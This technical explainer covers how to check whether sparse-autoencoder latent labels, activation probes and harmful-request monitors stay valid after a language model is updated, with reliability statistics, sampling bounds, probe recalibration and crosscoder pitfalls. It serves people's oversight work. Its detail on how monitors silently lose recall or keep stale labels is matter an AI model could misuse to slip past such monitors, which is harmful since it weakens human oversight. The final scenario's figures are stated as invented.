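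Suppose latent 5,000 is labeled "French legal terms". If it now fires on legal terms in any language, the judge will reject many of the activating excerpts, and the score will fall. But if it now fires only on French contracts, the label will pass even though it has become too broad, because every activating excerpt still fits it and random silent excerpts will almost never be French legal text.

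Harder negatives help with this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds as many as 50 excerpts on which the latent is silent but another latent with a similar decoder direction fires. After an update, excerpts on which the old latent fired but the adapted one doesn't are even better, and the correlation step has already found them. In the same paper, two language models write descriptions and test each other's, so that neither grades its own.

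### How far to trust the score

No source reports how often detection passes a false description, which is the error rate that matters most here. *DECODE* (2026), a tool for diagnosing bad descriptions, points out that latents have no correct description to compare with. Researchers have measured agreement with people, a bias towards broad descriptions, and how much scores vary between repeats of the test.

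Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between detection and human ratings, based on 81 descriptions. They got 0.69 with fuzzing, a variant in which the judge sees marked tokens and decides whether the marks are in the right place.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rough measure of the bias towards broad descriptions. It used language models to turn descriptions of latents into search patterns, then compared the matches with the latents' activity. About half of the descriptions tested were nearly perfect, and the rest covered too much text, to varying degrees. The test, which the paper describes as informal, probably favours latents that respond to particular words.

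*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of wrong latent descriptions from Neuronpedia. One description mentioned web development instructions, but text written to fit it didn't activate the latent, which responded to the programming language Dart. Another said "third-person singular verbs" for a latent that fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. These are hand-picked cases from a paper promoting its own method, so they can't show how common such errors are. They do suggest that it would be useful to also have a language model write ten texts that fit the old description and check whether the latent fires on them. According to FADE, a slightly inaccurate description is more likely to fail this test in a wide dictionary, where each latent covers less.

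The best evidence on repeatability comes from van der Ben, Roch and colleagues' *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026). They scored about 250 latents per experiment in Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, varying one part of the procedure at a time. They report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means each latent gets the same score every time the test is repeated, and 0 means the differences between latents' scores are noise.

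| What varied | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| random choice of excerpts | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| model writing the description | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Rewording a description barely changes how latents rank on detection, but it changes their ranking on fuzzing considerably. Fuzzing is therefore a poor choice for judging an old label, even though it agrees better with human judgments. The worrying result for detection is in the second row, where choosing different excerpts from the same texts changed most latents' relative scores, even though average scores stayed fairly steady.

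Averaging scores over several random draws of excerpts reduces the noise. If a single draw has an intraclass correlation of ρ and the draws are independent, the average of k draws has an intraclass correlation of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Reaching 0.5, the minimum that van der Ben and colleagues recommend, would take about five draws for Pythia and 13 or 14 for Apertus. Old labels may need fewer, since their draws seem to have changed the labels along with the test excerpts. The intraclass correlation also falls when most latents score about equally well, but a badly outdated label could still stand out then.

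A description may score poorly after the update because it was always poor. Scoring it on the old model with the same procedure checks for this, and it counts as a new failure only if it passed before and fails now. One possible rule for passing, with thresholds that are a matter of judgement, is that the judge must accept at least 70% of activating excerpts and reject at least 70% of silent ones, including the hard negatives. With 50 excerpts of each kind and a true rate of 80%, the measured rate has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so borderline descriptions should be retested on a new sample of excerpts.

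### Intervene when the name claims an effect

A label like "makes the model refuse" describes a latent's effect on the output, which detection can't test. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. It had no simple pattern in the input, and its detection score was only 0.6. Across their sample, latents with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so discarding every latent that fails a text-based test would lose some useful ones.

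The test is to strengthen the latent or remove its contribution while the model generates text. Paulo and colleagues score the result by asking how much more likely a language model finds the description z after reading the altered text:

S = average of [log p(z | text with the intervention) − log p(z | ordinary text)]

The strength of an intervention needs to be controlled, because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat itself, and repetition is easy to describe. The interventions compared were therefore ones that changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. The controls were random descriptions and randomly initialised dictionaries, and their scores were distributed quite differently from those of real latents and descriptions.

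To check a label after an update, researchers can run the same intervention on the old and new models with the same prompts, then repeat it with a few random latents at equal strength for comparison. If strengthening the "refusal" latent made the old model refuse but no longer affects the new one, the label no longer holds, even if the latent's firing pattern hasn't changed.

Similar decoder directions are a weak substitute for this test. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matches latents between dictionaries trained from different seeds and recommends reporting both how many pairs have similar decoder directions and how many pass a test on the output. It also suggests first screening pairs by the error at the dictionary's own layer, which takes less compute than the output test. The experiments used DINOv2, an image model whose weights didn't change, so their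 pass rates don't apply to an updated language model.

### Have a person read across the activation range

Reading the text that activates a feature takes the most work of any check. The reader needs to see weak activations as well as strong ones, because an update can add weak activations on new text without changing the strongest ones, as in the example with r = 0.95.

A workable plan is to take five excerpts from each quarter of the activation range for both the old and updated versions of a latent, then mix all 40 so that the reader can't tell which version an excerpt came from. The reader then rates how well the old description fits each excerpt. Paulo and colleagues' volunteers used a four-point scale, from a description unrelated to the text to one that fully describes the active tokens. If the ratings are clearly lower for the updated version, the description needs changing. At 15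 seconds per excerpt, one latent takes ten minutes. Published studies usually inspect around a hundred latents by hand, according to DECODE, which would take about 17 hours with this plan.

When the excerpts seem to have nothing in common, the latent may no longer follow any describable pattern. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes checking this with intruder detection, in which a judge tries to spot the one excerpt in a group that doesn't activate the latent. The test needs no description, so it can't show whether an old label is right, but if the judge keeps failing, there is little point in writing a new one.

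### What a sample of 300 can show

A random sample is enough to estimate how many of the 131,000 descriptions have gone wrong. If a share p of them is wrong, the chance that 300 random latents include no wrong description is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. So if none of the 300 descriptions is wrong, the overall error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The bound rises to 1.6% if one is wrong and 2.6% if three are.

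The 300 latents are 0.2% of the dictionary, so checking them costs about 0.2% as much as renaming all 131,000 and scoring the new names the same way. At the lowest prices given earlier, the check costs less than $2.

The bound covers only failures that the test can detect. If the test misses half of the false labels, 300 passes are compatible with a failure rate of 2%. The bound also holds only for the kind of text used in the test.

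Even a true failure rate of 1% would leave about 1,300 false names, and a random sample would identify almost none of them. If a monitor relies on 20 latents, a sample of 300 has only a 4.5% chance of including any of them. Even if all 20 names were false, the sample would most likely not reveal it.

An update may well concentrate its effects in this way. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning problems and found that this mainly shifted a small subset of latents tied to specific abilities. The refusal experiment by Galichin and colleagues is further evidence of this.

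*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives another example of an average that misses an important change. It compared Gemma Scope dictionaries with copies fine-tuned on LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations. Both did about equally well on next-token loss, but the fine-tuned dictionary reconstructed the direction associated with refusal more accurately. Its reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original direction (an angle of 11 degrees), compared with 0.86 (31 degrees) for the base dictionary.

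Every latent in a monitor therefore needs its own check. For 20 latents, fourteen draws of excerpts per latent would cost less than $2 at the lowest price, and reading them all would take a little over three hours.

### Checks for a probe

Checking a probe requires labelled examples that weren't used to fit it or set its threshold. The labeller shouldn't see the probe's scores, because they could sway borderline decisions in the probe's favour. If harmful requests are rare, someone else can use the scores to pick extra examples from the high, middle and low ranges, shuffle them, and pass them to the labeller without the scores. Error rates for the whole stream of requests must then weight each range by its share of that stream.

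Paraphrasing each request and counting how often the probe's decision changes tests whether the probe depends on wording. Changing a request's meaning while keeping nearly the same words tests whether the probe misses changes in meaning. The old probe on the old model is the baseline for both tests. A text-only classifier trained on the same examples is another useful baseline, since a probe that does no better may just be detecting vocabulary.

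The threshold has to be reset on text like the text the probe will monitor, then tested on other examples. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) shows why AUC isn't enough. Duan applied frozen probes to two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, after up to 12 updates each. Some updates were quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, and others were fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. The table gives medians over all updates. Recall is the share of positives caught when the threshold allows 1% false positives.

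| Probe | AUC before | Change in AUC | Change in recall | Tests losing at least 0.05 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 36% |
| high-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21% |
| personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57% |
| refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | 8% |

The probe for high-stakes situations lost hardly any AUC but missed 12 more of every 100 positives. These recall figures are rough because each probe had at most about 150 negative test examples, so a 1% false-positive rate depends on one or two prompts.

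The "refusal" probe also has a misleading name. Duan trained it to tell XSTest's safe prompts from its unsafe ones, regardless of whether the model refused them. Its stability therefore doesn't show that a probe for actual refusals would still work after an update that changes when the model refuses.

Losses depended heavily on the type of update. Only 2% of tests after quantization lost 0.05 AUC or more, compared with 43% after ordinary adapter training and 54% when the adapter was trained on a quantized model. Duan concludes that any fine-tuning calls for a new check, and that quantization needs only spot checks. His 2,520 tests overlap heavily because they include five probes per setting trained on mostly the same examples, but this overlap can't explain such a wide gap. The losses are larger than those Tsatsos saw after distillation. Duan's probes read the last token of the formatted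 prompt, and the losses fit Laubrock's finding that probes transfer worse at that position.

Duan also tried a repair that needs no new labels. He ran the same prompts through both models, fitted a linear map from the updated activations back to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the old probe. In a grid of 216 tests, 111 probes needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. His standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUC, but the probes for personal information had lost 0.13–0.15 and returned to about their original 0.855. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of activations made performance worse, so the gain comes from matching the two models.

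This repair has an advantage for label continuity because the map leaves the probe's weights unchanged, while re-fitting on new examples can make a probe rely on a new cue. But if the old probe detected vocabulary, the repaired one will too, so it needs the same checks as a re-fitted probe. Duan did not test paraphrases or a text-only classifier.

When there are many probes, Duan suggests using information available before the update to predict which are most likely to fail, and checking those first. With the same number of checks, his predictor found more failing probes than simple averages of past results did. On a model it hadn't been trained on, though, its advantage fell below the margin he had set in advance.

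### Crosscoders

All the checks so far start from an existing dictionary. A crosscoder is a new dictionary trained on both models at once. For each token it takes the base activation x_base and the chat activation x_chat from the same layer, and gives each latent a single value and two directions:

f_j = ReLU(e_j,base · x_base + e_j,chat · x_chat + b_j)

x̂_base = Σ f_j d_j,base + b_base

x̂_chat = Σ f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

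A latent that matters to both models should have two long directions. If d_j,base shrinks to nothing, the latent contributes only to the chat model, and researchers had taken such latents to be concepts that chat training introduced. Minder and colleagues show that the usual sparsity penalty can produce them by mistake. The penalty is

μ Σ f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

where μ sets its strength. It pushes every direction to be shorter, which can erase a weak one. Suppose a concept has length 1 in the chat model's activations and 0.3 in the base model's, f_j is 1, and the loss is half the squared error plus the penalty with μ = 0.4. The best length is then 0.6 for the chat direction and 0 for the base direction. The latent looks new, although the base model has the concept at about a third of the strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

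The other mistake is latent decoupling, in which a concept present in both models gets two latents instead of one shared latent. The two fire together, but one has only a base direction and the other has only a chat direction. The penalty adds up the lengths of the directions, so it is the same for both arrangements and doesn't push training toward the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical.

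Their test, latent scaling, asks how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base model. It finds the multiple β of the latent's chat contribution that best fits a target y, which can be either model's reconstruction error or its reconstruction:

β = Σ f_j (d_j,chat · y) / Σ f_j² ‖d_j,chat‖²

The sums run over tokens. The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's is near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has. For errors, they leave the latent's contribution in the chat model's error, which makes the ratio 0.3 in the example above. They count a latent as truly chat-specific if the ratio is below the cut-offs they chose, 0.2 for errors and 0.5 for reconstructions.

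On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder with the usual penalty had 3,176 chat-only latents, and most of them failed this test. The remedy is BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest latents across each batch, an average of k per token. Without the penalty, nothing shrinks weak directions, and a shared concept takes up one active latent instead of two. A BatchTopK crosscoder with the same L0 had fewer chat-only latents, but most of them were genuine. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 models.

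They also added chat-specific latents to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. Adding the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions at the start of a response, while adding the other half closed 6%. With the usual sparsity penalty, ranking latents by the lengths of their directions didn't identify the important ones.

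A crosscoder is the better tool for finding out what an update added, but it has a drawback for checking old names that BatchTopK doesn't remove. Each latent has one value for both models, so it can't fire on contracts in one and on French novels in the other. A name goes out of date when its latent starts to fire on different text, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell such a latent from a new one. A new crosscoder's latents also have no names. Training it requires running both models and training twice as many weights per latent, so by the earlier estimate it would take about twice as much compute as training an ordinary dictionary on the same number of tokens.

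### A worked decision

Suppose a team has a label for each of the 131,000 latents in the Mistral-7B dictionary and a monitor built on 20 of them, then switches to Mistral-7B-Instruct. The team has four options. The cut-offs in the table are unsourced judgements.

| What the checks find | Decision |
|---|---|
| FVU rises by less than 0.02, no new failures in 300 sampled names, every monitored latent passes | reuse the dictionary unchanged |
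| FVU rises by more, or a monitored latent fits badly, and a short fine-tune corrects it | adapt briefly, then check again |
| reconstruction is good, but names fail | relabel the affected latents, or all of them if more than 5% of the sample fails |
| FVU is still more than 0.05 above its old level after fine-tuning | retrain from scratch and write new names |

The old dictionary's FVU was 0.32 on the base model and is 0.39 on the chat model, so the team can't reuse it unchanged. Gupte and colleagues define a staleness penalty as the error of the fixed dictionary minus the error of an ideally adapted one. A dictionary trained from scratch on the chat model has an FVU of 0.31, so the penalty is roughly 0.08. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, the original write-up of the Mistral experiment, a short fine-tune recovered about that much, so the team runs one too, for about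 50 cents. If the FVU had started above 1, as it did for the Gemma model fine-tuned on Python, the team could reasonably have skipped the fine-tune and retrained.

The remaining figures are invented. After adaptation, 118,000 latents have a correlation of r = 0.9 or higher, 9,000 are between 0.5 and 0.9, and 4,000 are below 0.5 or no longer activate. The team scores 300 names from the first group on both models and finds no new failures, so it keeps all 118,000 names, accepting that up to 1,200 may be false. It doesn't test the second group, because scoring 300 of those names would cost about as much as rewriting all 9,000 at the lowest price. It relabels both smaller groups, except for the latents that no longer activate, whose names it deletes. The new names cost between $3 and $73.

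The team checks each of the 20 monitored latents individually, whichever group it is in. Suppose 15 pass, three now fire on ordinary questions about medicines as well as on harmful requests, and two no longer fire. The team relabels the three and replaces all five in the monitor. To find replacements, it ranks the adapted dictionary's latents by how much more strongly they fire on harmful instructions than on harmless ones in the chat model, then puts the best candidates through the same checks. It recalibrates the monitor's threshold on fresh conversations before switching the monitor back on.
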